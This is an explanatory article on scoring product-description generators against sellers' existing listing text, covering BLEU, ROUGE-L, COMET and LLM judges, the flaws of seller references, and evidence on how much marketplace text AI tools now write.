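# Product text as ground truth: evaluating text generators against references that a model may have written

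## What does it mean to use product text as ground truth?

A product description generator is a program that writes the text on a shop's product pages. It takes a record of the product (name, category, material, size, sometimes a photograph) and produces a title, a list of features or a few sentences of sales copy. Most are now large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on enormous amounts of text and produce new text piece by piece.

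Developers need to know whether the generator's output is any good. Paying people to grade thousands of descriptions is slow, and they have to start again whenever the generator changes. But a shop already has a description for nearly everything it sells, so developers often treat that text as the right answer, have the generator write its own from the same record, and compute how similar the two are. Researchers call the answers they treat as correct when scoring a system "ground truth", and a text used this way a "reference".

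The term "ground truth" fits some tasks better than others. A bottle has one true capacity, but it can be described acceptably in many ways and badly in even more. The seller's text is one of these possible descriptions. It used to be reasonable to assume that a person had written it, but many sellers now write with AI tools, so the reference may have come from the generator being tested or a closely related one.

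### Target, rival, source of facts

A test can use a seller's text in quite different ways, and a weakness that makes the text unsuitable for one use may not matter for another.

When product text is used as a target, a generator's output should resemble it. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models at eBay that took a photograph of an item and wrote a listing title with attributes such as brand and colour. The test set held 100,000 existing listings that people had checked for accuracy. One of the metrics was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the output and reference share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of each text. The best model scored 0.63 out of 1, against 0.42 for the same base model trained on raw listings. The researchers did not expect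 any model to reach 1, because many items have several valid titles. For training, they had a larger model rewrite the sellers' titles to remove whatever the photograph could not confirm, such as a shoe size or "SHIP FAST", so the generator learned partly from model-written text even though people had checked the test references.

When the seller's text is used as a rival, a shopper, an expert or another model compares it with the generator's text and picks the better one. The generator's text doesn't need to resemble the seller's. If the seller's text is sloppily written, this comparison makes a mediocre generator look better than it is, whereas using the same text as a target lowers a good generator's score.

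When product text is used as a source of facts, it (or the product record behind it) determines what the output may claim, and its wording doesn't matter. *Stick to Facts* (2025), which describes a generator from before the era of large language models, gives the example of a description with the wrong brand and style for a pair of jeans. Such a text is unacceptable in a working shop, however well it reads. But the check is only as reliable as its source. *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) measured hallucination (invented content) by comparing each description with product attributes that the same model had predicted from the picture. A description can match those attributes perfectly and still be wrong, as the paper acknowledges.

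### Counting shared words

The best-known numerical measure of resemblance is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced for machine translation. Their premise was that a machine's translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Dividing each count by the total number of words or sequences of that length in the output gives a precision. BLEU multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root.

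Two corrections keep an output from scoring well just by repeating words or being short. A word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so an output that repeats "bottle" nine times gets one match if the reference has the word once. If the output is shorter than the reference, its score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference's length and c is the output's.

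Suppose the manufacturer's record lists an insulated steel bottle that holds 750 ml and keeps drinks cold for 24 hours and hot for 12. The reference is the seller's page, which reads "steel bottle 750 ml keeps drinks cold 24 hours". One generator writes "steel bottle 750 ml keeps drinks hot 24 hours", which is false. Another writes "insulated flask three quarters of a litre chills drinks for a day", which is clumsy but true.

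| Matches with the reference | False copy | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 1 of 12 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 0 of 11 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 0 of 10 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |

For the false copy, the product of the four fractions is about 0.19, and its fourth root is 0.66. The length factor is 1 because both texts have nine words. The paraphrase shares only the word "drinks", so at least one of its fractions is zero, which makes its whole score zero. ROUGE-L also ranks the false copy higher, at 0.89 to the paraphrase's 0.10. The word that makes the copy false lowers its scores no more than a harmless synonym would have.

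BLEU is only partly responsible for this problem. Papineni and colleagues warned that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgement, and designed the metric to be averaged over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording should cancel out. Averaging helps if every generator departs from the references in the same haphazard way, but not if only one of them tends to use the same phrasing as the references. Even a competent person's translations score low. In the 2002 experiments, a native English speaker's translations of about 500 sentences scored 0.26 against two professional reference translations, and the best of three machine systems scored 0.09.

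A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words. It gives partial credit when the output has "bottles" and the reference has "bottle", so it penalizes different word endings less. It doesn't account for the similar meanings of "flask" and "bottle", and it can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Learned metrics and LLM judges

Learned metrics are meant to compare meaning. The most widely used is COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), also built for translation. It takes in the source sentence, the machine's output and a human reference. A pretrained multilingual network turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. A second network predicts the rating that a human assessor would give. Its inputs are the vectors of the output and the reference, along with products and differences that show how far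 the output lies from the reference and from the source. COMET's developers trained it on many past human ratings.

When a metric compares word vectors, "flask" and "bottle" can count as close, so the paraphrase has a better chance of scoring well. But "hot" and "cold" often lie close together too, because they appear in much the same contexts. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET blank lines in place of English-to-German translations. These should have scored zero but averaged 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real translation system and 0.373 for a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject. A COMET score therefore means little unless it is compared with other COMET scores from the same set-up. Product text adds another difficulty, because the ratings used to train COMET are all ratings of translations, whereas product text is generated from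 a table of attributes or a photograph.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores outputs or chooses between them. The tester gives it instructions ("decide which description is better; check the facts") and one or two outputs, and may also supply the product record, a reference, or both. In the bottle example, a judge given neither has no grounds for marking down "hot", since plenty of steel bottles do keep drinks hot.

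In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference helps an LLM judge, using general instructions and summaries, not product text. They had eleven open models choose between pairs of answers and counted how often the choice matched the one people had made. The judges matched people 73.7% of the time without a reference, 74.0% with an older prompt that supplied a reference but little advice on how to use it, and 79.1% with a reference and detailed advice. Most of the datasets had no human-written references, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, write them. These references made the judging more accurate, which is a good reason not to dismiss a reference merely because a model wrote it. LLM judges also have biases, including self-bias, the advantage a model gains from a test it helped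 to write or judge.

### Two early studies, and what they state about their human texts

Research on product descriptions adopted these habits early in the LLM period. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Product Descriptions in eCommerce*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Walmart used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. They split a set of catalogue items in half by relevance, trained the model on descriptions from the more relevant half, and had it rewrite those in the other half. The training rewarded both likely wording and a high predicted click rate.

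They scored the rewrites on closeness to what they call "optimal product descriptions", using BM25, a search-engine formula that counts the terms two texts share and gives rare terms more weight. The original weak descriptions scored 66.44, the rewrites 78.65 and the better half of the catalogue 82.76. A separate score, based on volunteers' ratings from 1 to 5, rose from 0.68 to 0.76, with the better half at 0.82. The volunteers' ratings are the stronger evidence, because BM25 also counts words and would score the bottle example much as BLEU does.

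One of their own examples shows what such a measure can miss. The original text for a pair of women's jeggings gave the fabric blend and inseam, said they were machine washable and imported, and noted that the model in the photograph was 5'11" and wore a size 1X. The rewrite kept the blend and inseam but dropped the washing advice, the origin and the model's size. It also added a claim that nothing in the original supports, that the fabric would "assure durability and longevity".

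Zhou and colleagues call their training texts "authentic product descriptions from Walmart", where "authentic" refers to where the texts were found. They don't identify the writers when describing the dataset, or explain which descriptions counted as optimal when describing the metric. They note that writing descriptions had historically been manual work. That was probably still true of most of the catalogue in 2023, but it is an assumption.

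Ghosh (2024), in *Machine Generated Product Advertisements*, treated the human text as a competitor to the models' output. Four models (GPT-2, Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and ChatGPT-4) wrote descriptions of 100 products, and the study scored these and the "human-written" descriptions on seven measures, most of them simple formulas. Persuasiveness was the share of words from a fixed list of persuasive ones, and clarity was the inverse of average word length. The human texts came out ahead on persuasiveness (0.077 to ChatGPT-4's 0.062), emotional appeal and calls to action, and tied with ChatGPT-4 on search keywords. GPT-2, a 2019 model whose output Ghosh describes as incoherent, scored highest on clarity, and the human texts scored lowest. None of the measures checked a description against the facts of the product.

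The human texts came from a public dataset of Amazon descriptions, and Ghosh presents them as authentic, real-world examples. Again, the evidence shows where the texts came from, but nothing in the study's description of its data shows that people wrote them. The dataset's name ends in "vlm", the usual abbreviation for vision-language model, which suggests that someone prepared it for training models on pictures and text, where authorship hardly matters. If a model wrote some of the 100 texts, the study was partly comparing models with each other, and its conclusions about what human writers do better are no longer well supported.

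Both studies are now dated in their models and, to some extent, their methods. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) tested a shop's advertising copy with rule checks and LLM evaluation, and reported clicks and sales. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), built at the Chinese retailer JD.com, contains 3,861 requests from 69 writing tasks, including product content. Three LLM judges score each response on separate abilities, such as fidelity to the input, and a formula fitted to the preferences of retail practitioners combines the scores. On held-out requests, the combined score agreed with people on 89% of pairs, compared with 79% when the same judges gave a single overall score. The scoring uses no reference text, but the requests still need facts, and a shop's text can supply them even when it is no longer the target for the output.

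### Good, and independent

Papineni and colleagues listed two requirements for their method: a measure of closeness and a supply of "good quality human reference translations". In 2002 nobody needed to ask how "good quality" and "human" differed. "Good quality" is about whether the text deserves imitation, while "human" also implicitly guaranteed that the reference had not come from the machine under test.

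A product text can be a good reference without being independent of the generator it is used to test, and the reverse is also possible. A good reference describes the product truthfully, includes what a shopper needs and reads well. Judging its independence requires its provenance, the record of who or what wrote it, when and with which tools. If a seller types "hot" instead of "cold", the reference is independent but wrong, and the false version of the bottle text gets full marks. Now suppose that a generator wrote the accurate version, the seller pasted it into the page, and a year later the shop tests the same generator against that page. The reference is good, but the generator can get a perfect score by repeating itself, while a competitor that writes the sentence about the flask gets zero.

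## Is a seller's text a good standard when a person wrote it?

If a person wrote every description in a test set, the references are independent of the generators, but sellers write to sell, and their text can differ a good deal from an accurate description. They readily praise a product and tend not to mention its drawbacks. They pack titles with search terms, sometimes including the names of other products, so that shoppers will find the item. A seller with hundreds of items to list may also paste in the manufacturer's copy, or last year's, and change a word or two. The description may lack details a shopper wants, such as whether a bottle fits a bicycle cage, because the seller may never have measured it.

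### What goes wrong in listings

Studies of catalogues describe sellers' errors better than they measure how common those errors are. *Solving Price Per Unit Problem Around the World* (2022), a paper on calculating prices per unit of weight or volume, describes sellers entering the wrong unit or quantity, and listings whose title and picture give different sizes. In some stores, less popular products had more missing and inconsistent attributes. A test set drawn at random from a catalogue will contain many of these less popular products.

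*Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families* (2026) sorts errors in product options by the harm they do. If a page offers both "XL" and "Extra Large", customers have to work out whether these are different sizes, and if it offers "Large" and "10", they can't compare the two. An error is less serious when it is consistent. Customers can still follow the pattern if every colour name includes a pack count, but the list misleads them if only some do.

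A seller's text often leaves out product details. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of language models to check product attributes, gives the examples of a wall clock whose text gives no information on whether it has an alarm, and a utility cart described as having wheels but without the type of caster.

The error rates in this literature can easily be mistaken for rates of sellers' errors. *SynthAVE* reports an error rate of 14.5% for wall art, but the errors are the panel's. *PRAISE* (2025), which compares extracted product attributes with sellers' descriptions, also reports the tool's own mistakes. A reliable rate of sellers' errors across a whole catalogue is hard to find, so the case against using their text as a standard depends more on the kinds of faults it has than on how common they are.

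Errors and omissions in a seller's text affect test scores differently. If the seller typed "hot" for "cold", the test rewards any generator that repeats the error. If the seller left out the bottle's capacity, BLEU penalizes any generator that states it, because those words have no match in the reference.

### The ceiling argument

Missing facts lead to a more general problem, which affects even a reference with no false statements in it:

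1. A similarity metric gives its highest score to an output that is identical to the reference.
2. A description that is better than the reference has to differ from it somewhere.
3. The better description therefore scores lower than a word-for-word copy of the worse one.
4. The more a generator improves on the seller's text, the more it has to change, so its score tends to go on falling.

The seller's page for the steel bottle left out two facts from the manufacturer's record, that the bottle is insulated and that it keeps drinks hot for 12 hours. A generator that adds both might write "insulated steel bottle 750 ml keeps drinks cold 24 hours hot 12 hours". That text has a BLEU score of 0.65. The false copy, in which the bottle keeps drinks hot for 24 hours, scored 0.66, and repeating the seller's text would score 1.

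The first step is strictly true of metrics that count shared words, but only roughly true of COMET, which also uses the source text and could in principle score a good output above a bad reference.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) shows the same problem in translation. In one example from FLORES-200, a widely used test set, the human reference leaves out part of the original sentence. GPT-4 and a smaller translation model both translate that part correctly but lose points for it because the reference lacks it.

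How much the ceiling matters depends on how good the generator is. If it writes worse than almost every seller, improving it mostly brings its text closer to theirs, and the score rises as it should. In a crude model, each text has a single quality value, and the score falls in proportion to the gap between the output's quality and the reference's. A small improvement in the generator then raises its score on products where the seller wrote better and lowers it by the same amount where the seller wrote worse. If the generator beats the seller on a share p of the products, the net effect is proportional to (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. At p = 0.1, the average score is 80% as sensitive to improvement as it is at p = 0. At p = 0.5, a small improvement doesn't change the average score, and above that it lowers it.

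Real texts differ in many ways besides quality, so the turning point won't be exactly a half. But a metric can evidently work well for years and then stop working because the generators improved, even though no one changed the metric or the references.

Something similar has been happening in translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines evaluations run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where research groups enter their systems and people rate them. In some of these evaluations, raters mark every error they find and assess the human reference the same way as the machine translations. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth of 19. Raters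 found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

The 2024 result depends partly on the rating method. A different method, used on 11 language pairs that year, placed the human references in the top group for seven. But people translated those references specifically for a test. Text that a seller wrote in a hurry is probably easier to beat, although this is inferred from translation rather than measured on product text.

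### References that reward a style

A reference can also distort a test without containing errors. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found this in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, using the 22 English-to-German systems entered at WMT in 2019. They had linguists paraphrase the official references as heavily as possible without changing the meaning. Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. The researchers suspect that part of this gap is because unfamiliar sentence structures are harder to rate.

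Yet BLEU's ranking of the systems was closer to people's ranking when it used the paraphrases. Kendall's tau between the two rankings rose from 0.72 to 0.79, where 1 means they agree on every pair and −1 means one reverses the other.

This is because human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the source text, which linguists call "translationese". A system that does the same will match their translations more often. Freitag and colleagues listed the four-item sequences that the winning system shared most often with the original references. The German for ", he said." was the most frequent, with 28 matches. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches had more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

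The effect was strong enough to put three further systems in the wrong order. The first had learned only from existing translations. The other two also used additional German text, which made their output more natural. One used it for an automatic rewriting step and the other for back-translation, where a model translates the German into English to create more training pairs.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, original references | BLEU, paraphrased references |
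|---|---|---|---|
| Existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the original references put the system that people rated worst in first place. Scoring against the paraphrases put all three systems in the same order as the human ratings, though only a few tenths of a point separated them. The researchers also built a reference set from the best-rated of four versions of each sentence. Raters gave this set 95.3, the highest score of any set, but scoring against it put the second-best system last.

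These systems date from 2019 or earlier, and nobody would use them now. The result about references is less dated, because it concerns how output scores higher when it shares a habit with the reference. Sellers have habits too, such as stock phrases ("perfect for any occasion") and strings of search terms. If the translation result carries over to product text, a generator that picks up these habits will gain points relative to one that writes plainly, regardless of which one shoppers prefer.

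### Found text in news summarisation

Like sellers' product texts, the standard references for news summarisation were written by people for another purpose. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the bullet-point highlights that accompanied articles on the two websites, and XSum uses the bold-type opening of BBC articles. Neither was meant as a complete and faithful summary of the article.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked people to rate these references together with the output of ten language models and two older specialised systems. On 100 XSum articles, the raters judged only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries from the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model. The references also beat few of the systems on the other measures. These models are old now, but they were already too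 good for comparison with the references to separate good summaries from bad ones.

Reference-based metrics were useful for measuring the qualities that the references had. On XSum, ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems had a tau of −0.27 with people's ratings of faithfulness, so the systems that scored higher tended to be less faithful. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the references were more relevant to their articles, its tau with ratings of relevance was 0.72.

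The researchers then hired six freelance writers for their experience with blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions, and had them summarise some of the same articles. Raters found 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful. When the researchers recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the new summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. The metric and the systems were the same, so the original references had caused much of the trouble.

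Poor references also made the generators' output worse. Giving the same GPT-3 model five XSum references as examples lowered its faithfulness from 97% to 77%. A shop that gives a generator its sellers' texts to imitate runs a similar risk.

Later researchers have often replaced bad references with model-written ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) did so for speed and because the original references were poor. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU agreed better with human preferences on general instructions when given more model-written references, especially from stronger models. These references are better than the ones they replace, but they are not independent of the models that wrote them.

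### The best text was not the best reference

The natural remedy for bad references is to pay for excellent ones. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group in Prague and Zurich tried this for English-to-Czech news. Two translators who also work on translation theory produced each translation together. One drafted and the other criticised until both agreed on every sentence. They had planned to combine the best parts of three existing agency translations, but often found these too poor to use. One agency translation turned Professor Blair Grubb, whose university was not named, into a professor at "Blair Brubb University". Eleven Czech annotators compared the new translations with the agency ones and rated the new ones significantly higher.

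In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) then used all four sets as references and measured how well six metrics agreed with people on individual sentences. The numbers are small because agreement is much lower on single sentences than on whole systems.

| Reference set, from lowest to highest quality | Average tau over six metrics |
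|---|---|
| R1, standard agency | 0.129 |
| R2, standard agency | 0.141 |
| R3, better agency | 0.154 |
| R4, the expert pair | 0.147 |

The worst translations made the worst references, but the best translations made only the second-best references. Zouhar and Bojar think the experts who wrote the best translations had restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, which made them harder for the metrics to match with the stiffer output of the 2020 systems. They expect the expert versions to do better with newer models that write more fluently. The differences are modest, the dataset is small and covers one language pair, and results for the newer of the two COMET versions barely differed across the four sets.

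This seems to contradict the German study, where restructured sentences helped. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one ranked whole systems and the other scored single sentences, and the German paraphrases were deliberately worded as differently as possible from the original. In both studies, though, people's ratings of a reference were a poor guide to its usefulness.

One of the Czech examples shows how much the wording of the reference alone can change a score. A system's translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" scored from 10 to 100 on BLEU, depending on which of 13 good references was used. COMET, a learned metric, ranged from 78 to 131 on its own scale. In this case, both metrics gave their highest score when the reference was identical to the output.

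Editing the references helped in most cases. After professional translators revised the R1 set, the average tau rose by 0.025, while revising the expert set added only 0.002. People had translated most of the four sets, but R1, according to the researchers, consists largely of corrected output from one of the systems in the competition. R1 was the worst reference of the four, though its low quality may be enough to explain that. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether machine drafts corrected by a person make good references.

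### When faults cancel out

A defender of sellers' text can accept all of this and still use the text to compare generators. Developers usually want to know which of two generators is better, and a fault that lowers both scores equally doesn't change their order. Let Q be the score a generator would get against a flawless reference, and F the points it loses because of the reference's faults. The measured difference between generators A and B is then (Q_A − Q_B) − (F_A − F_B). If A is truly better, it still scores higher as long as F_A − F_B is smaller than Q_A − Q_B, however large F_A and F_B are.

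There is good evidence for this reply. Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged references in seven ways and checked whether metrics still ranked nine translation systems in the same order. With five kinds of damage, including typos, untranslated fragments and added sentences, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reference-based metrics were still among those that agreed best with human judgments at WMT in 2025, although the 2026 event ran ten language pairs without any human references.

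Wrong names did more harm. When Kim and colleagues replaced the names in the references with others of the same kind, up to eight pairs changed places under chrF, and between one and three did under the two strongest learned metrics. The chrF result needs some caution because GPT-5.5 made the alterations and may have changed more than the names. The altered references raised scores by 43 points on average, far more than a changed name should. The weakness still matters for product text, because brands and model numbers are names too, and a seller who reuses an old listing can easily leave the old ones in.

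The reply also gets weaker as generators become more alike, because a smaller real lead is easier to overturn. BLEU ranked the 22 German systems fairly well overall, since almost any metric can separate the best from the worst. But it ranked the leaders poorly, giving the system with the highest human rating a lower score than any of the next five.

A shop can fairly compare generators against its sellers' text if the faults in that text lower every generator's score by about the same amount. Typing errors and random slips probably do, but omissions most hurt the score of the generator that reports the record most fully, and padding favors any generator that has learned to pad. In the news study, ROUGE-L gave higher scores to systems trained on the datasets' own references than to general language models whose summaries people rated as more relevant. When the researchers compared the general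 models only with each other, a lead of more than 0.05 usually did mean a better summary. If a shop trains a generator on its own listings and tests it on other listings against an outside model, its own generator has the same kind of advantage as the trained news systems, because it has learned what the shop's sellers leave out.

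## How much product text do models now write?

The faults described so far occur even when people wrote every reference. For recent listings, a model may have written the text, and no large marketplace appears to publish the share of its product descriptions that models wrote. The available evidence is companies' counts of how many sellers use their AI tools, and estimates from detectors, which are programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The companies' counts suggest that AI-written listings are widespread, but a study of Etsy that used a detector estimated that under 4% of recent listings were mostly AI-written.

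### What the marketplaces count

Amazon introduced its generative listing tools in 2023. A seller types a few words, uploads a photo or links to an existing web page, and the tool returns a title, bullet points, a description and attributes such as colour. PYMNTS's *Amazon Introduces GenAI to Create Product Listings From Sellers' Websites* reported that more than 100,000 sellers had used the tools early on and had approved nearly 80% of the generated listings with minimal edits. By May 2025, Amazon said that more than 900,000 sellers had used them and had accepted the text with little or no editing about 90% of the time.

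That September Amazon raised the count to 1.3 million, though reports differ on what it covers. GeekWire applies it to all of Amazon's generative tools for sellers, including one that drafts advertisements, while EMARKETER's *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient* applies it to the listing tool alone.

More recently, Amazon reported the number of listings instead of sellers. Independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025, or about 33,000 a day, according to Amazon's summary of its *Small Business Empowerment Report* (2026).

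eBay's numbers are much larger. By August 2025, according to Modern Retail's *Hoping to sway sellers, eBay steps up AI tools* (2025), more than 10 million sellers had used at least one of its AI tools, and they had created more than 200 million listings with them since 2023. The pace had reached about 500,000 a day. Even if eBay had launched the tools on the last day of 2023, the average up to then would have been only about 340,000 a day, so use was evidently growing. However, the tools include photo editors, so some of these listings may contain no generated text at all.

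At that time an eBay vice-president told Modern Retail that all the tools were optional. eBay has since released a version that builds listings from images alone (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). *eBay Calls AI Magical Listing A Success Amid Growing Seller Complaints* (Morton, 2026) collects complaints from sellers who could no longer start a listing in the phone app without first taking a picture for the AI, and who found no setting to turn it off. eBay was extending this version to new and returning sellers in four countries. If sellers can't easily avoid a tool, the number who have used it is weaker evidence that they wanted its text.

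Shopify, whose software runs independent online shops, includes an AI tool for writing product descriptions in its paid plans at no extra charge. The tool is therefore widely available, but that doesn't show how many merchants use it.

### Why a count of users is not a share of listings

Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports more than 2 million independent merchants on Amazon. The share of sellers who currently use AI can't be found by dividing 1.3 million by 2 million (65%), because the 1.3 million includes anyone who tried the tool once in 2023 and then closed their shop, while the 2 million excludes them. The 65% is an even worse estimate of the share of listings, because one seller may have three products and another three thousand.

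Value Added Resource's *eBay Q4 2025 Earnings* gives a total of roughly 2.5 billion listings on eBay, and the 200 million made with eBay's own tools equal 8% of that. Many of those must have sold or expired, so the tools probably accounted for less than 8% of the listings on the site in August 2025. This rough upper limit doesn't cover sellers who paste in text from ChatGPT or another outside tool. It also rises quickly, since at 500,000 a day sellers would create another 200 million listings with eBay's tools in 400 days.

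The share of listings can also differ from the share of sellers because people who use AI may list more. eBay's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that the company sees 50% more listings per US seller when people use its tool. If that figure compares users with non-users, and a fifth of sellers use the tool, users would post about 27% of new listings. For every 80 listings posted by 80 non-users, 20 users would post 30, out of a total of 110.

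Amazon's 90% acceptance rate covers only text the tool wrote for sellers who used it. If a share u of all descriptions began in the tool, about 0.9u reached the page nearly unchanged, which is 1.8% of all descriptions if u is 2% and 54% if u is 60%. The rate does indicate that most of the tool's published text is close to the model's own wording, so a tester who collects that text as a reference is usually collecting model output with few changes.

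Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, because a busy seller may approve a draft without reading it closely. Amazon also reports that listings made with its tools have 40% higher "listing quality", but it measures quality partly by acceptance rates. On the same page, Amazon says the tools generate more than 70% of required product attributes, but this figure is also weak evidence of who wrote the sentences in a description.

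A listing made with AI may not have an AI-written description. Value Added Resource's *Magical Listing Revisited* tested eBay's tool and found that the description was blank by default, and that eBay copied in the AI-written title if the seller left it blank. Morton describes a seller's family who got around the tool by photographing nothing, so that the AI had nothing to describe, and then deleting the photograph. A count of listings that passed through the tool could include theirs, although they wrote the text themselves.

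The tool's mistakes can also end up in references if the seller doesn't correct them. Morton reports that the tool misidentified a sea turtle mousepad in a picture as a ceramic decorative plaque and wrote the title and item details for a plaque.

### What a detector found on Etsy

Detectors avoid some of these problems because they examine the published text, whichever tool the seller used. The largest study of this kind on a marketplace, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), mainly examined whether sellers' text had changed in ways that influence AI agents, programs that browse and choose products on a person's behalf. It used a detector to check whether AI writing could explain its findings.

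Their data covered over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, as they stood in November 2025. Sellers had created about 1.06 million of these before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and 5.0 million between then and August 2025. The researchers ran a sample through a commercial detector from Pangram and counted a listing as mostly AI-written if the detector flagged at least half of its text. By this measure, none of the 2,295 older listings in the sample were mostly AI-written, and under 4% of the 2,256 later ones were.

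The researchers drew listings from every part of the range of scores on their main measure, described below, so rare kinds of listing carried more weight in the sample than they do on Etsy. This probably makes little difference, because the flagged share was nearly the same across the range.

The 50% threshold matters more, because a listing can contain generated text without counting as mostly AI-written. For example, a seller might ask a chatbot for an opening paragraph and then add a longer section on sizes, postage and returns. Frey and Ethayarajh also measured the average proportion of each listing that the detector flagged. That was low too, so there are probably not many listings just under the threshold. Lighter use, such as having a model correct the grammar, is harder to rule out. The figure also depends on the detector catching most of the generated text.

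The later listings span nearly three years, so the result is an average over a period when the tools were spreading. Etsy's sellers may also have more reason than most to write their own text, since many of their buyers want something personal. The study therefore doesn't support a figure of 4% for Amazon or eBay, where the company offers sellers a text generator.

### Text that suits machine readers

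Frey and Ethayarajh's main finding concerns how well a listing's text predicts whether an AI agent will select the product. They had GPT-5-mini, standing in for the ordinary version of ChatGPT, read each title and description and select or reject the product, with instructions to be very selective. They balanced the data so that half the decisions were selections. For each period, they trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the decision from the text, and another to predict it without the text.

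The measure, in bits, compares the probabilities that these two copies gave to the decision GPT-5-mini had actually made:

information = log₂ p(decision, given the text) − log₂ p(decision, without the text)

Without the text, the model can do no better than 50% on balanced data. If the text raises that to 80%, it carries log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If the text makes the decision certain, it carries 1 bit.

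The average was 0.645 bits for listings from before ChatGPT and 0.788 for later ones, a rise of 0.143 out of a possible 0.355. This is roughly equivalent to the probability the model gave the actual decision rising from 78% to 86%. A listing also scores well if its text makes a rejection easy to predict, so the higher average doesn't mean that agents chose the later products more often.

To test whether people also found the later listings more informative, the researchers recruited 689 participants online. Each participant saw ten older and ten later listings, decided whether each product appealed, and estimated how likely someone would be to guess that decision from the listing and a few facts about the participant. Among the 525 whose answers were consistent enough to use, the change in information from older to later listings was −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014),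 so the study detected no change for people. This is only loosely comparable with the machine result, because participants estimated their own predictability, whereas the researchers measured the agent's directly.

Frey and Ethayarajh tested whether sellers' use of AI to write listings could explain the machine result. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite the older listings while keeping their facts, which raised the measure by only 0.019 bits, about an eighth of the observed rise. Together with the low detector figure, this is fairly good evidence that machine writing was not the main cause. It isn't conclusive, because the test covered only one model's rewrites, and a seller who has a chatbot draft a listing from scratch may get different content as well as different wording.

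The timing is consistent with sellers adapting to AI. The measure was roughly flat from 2019 to 2022, which counts against a gradual trend in how people write listings. It jumped in the first half of 2023, fell back, and rose again from late 2024, around the time ChatGPT became able to search live web pages. Drug labels, whose wording follows government templates, showed no comparable rise. The change also varied by product, from 0.29 bits for clothing to nearly zero for art and collectibles, where buyers may dislike signs of AI.

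But the data are observational, and the researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Sellers also needn't have been targeting agents deliberately. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, describes seller forums where people debated how to optimise for automation, but other sellers could have copied listings that sold well.

This means that human-written references can also change in response to AI. A listing written entirely by a person in 2025 may differ from one written in 2019 because the seller had machine readers in mind or imitated someone who did. The study didn't measure whether this brings the text closer to a generator's output, and it may not. Some words that made the agent's decisions easier to predict, such as "junk" and "scarce", are hardly typical of AI sales copy, while "radiance" and "cheery" made the decisions harder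 to predict.

### The wider web

In a much broader survey, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found higher numbers. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran all 490,000 through an open detector, also from Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

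The 35% figure covers only web pages that include a publication date. Pew Research Center, which did the analysis, says in its methodology that 10% to 15% of pages include one and that they are not a random selection. A shop's product page may well have no date.

The survey breaks its results down by the ending of the web address, but doesn't separate commercial pages from others. In the first half of 2026, the share was 9.4% for .com, 4.6% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The .com figure can't stand in for product text, because newspapers, blogs and forums also use .com addresses.

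| Share | Texts it covers | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | Etsy listings created from November 2022 to August 2025 | At least half of the text flagged |
| 10% | English-language web pages in July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing |
| 35% | The dated pages among them, published after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI writing or editing |
| At most about 8% | eBay listings in August 2025 | Seller used one of eBay's own AI tools, for text or photographs |

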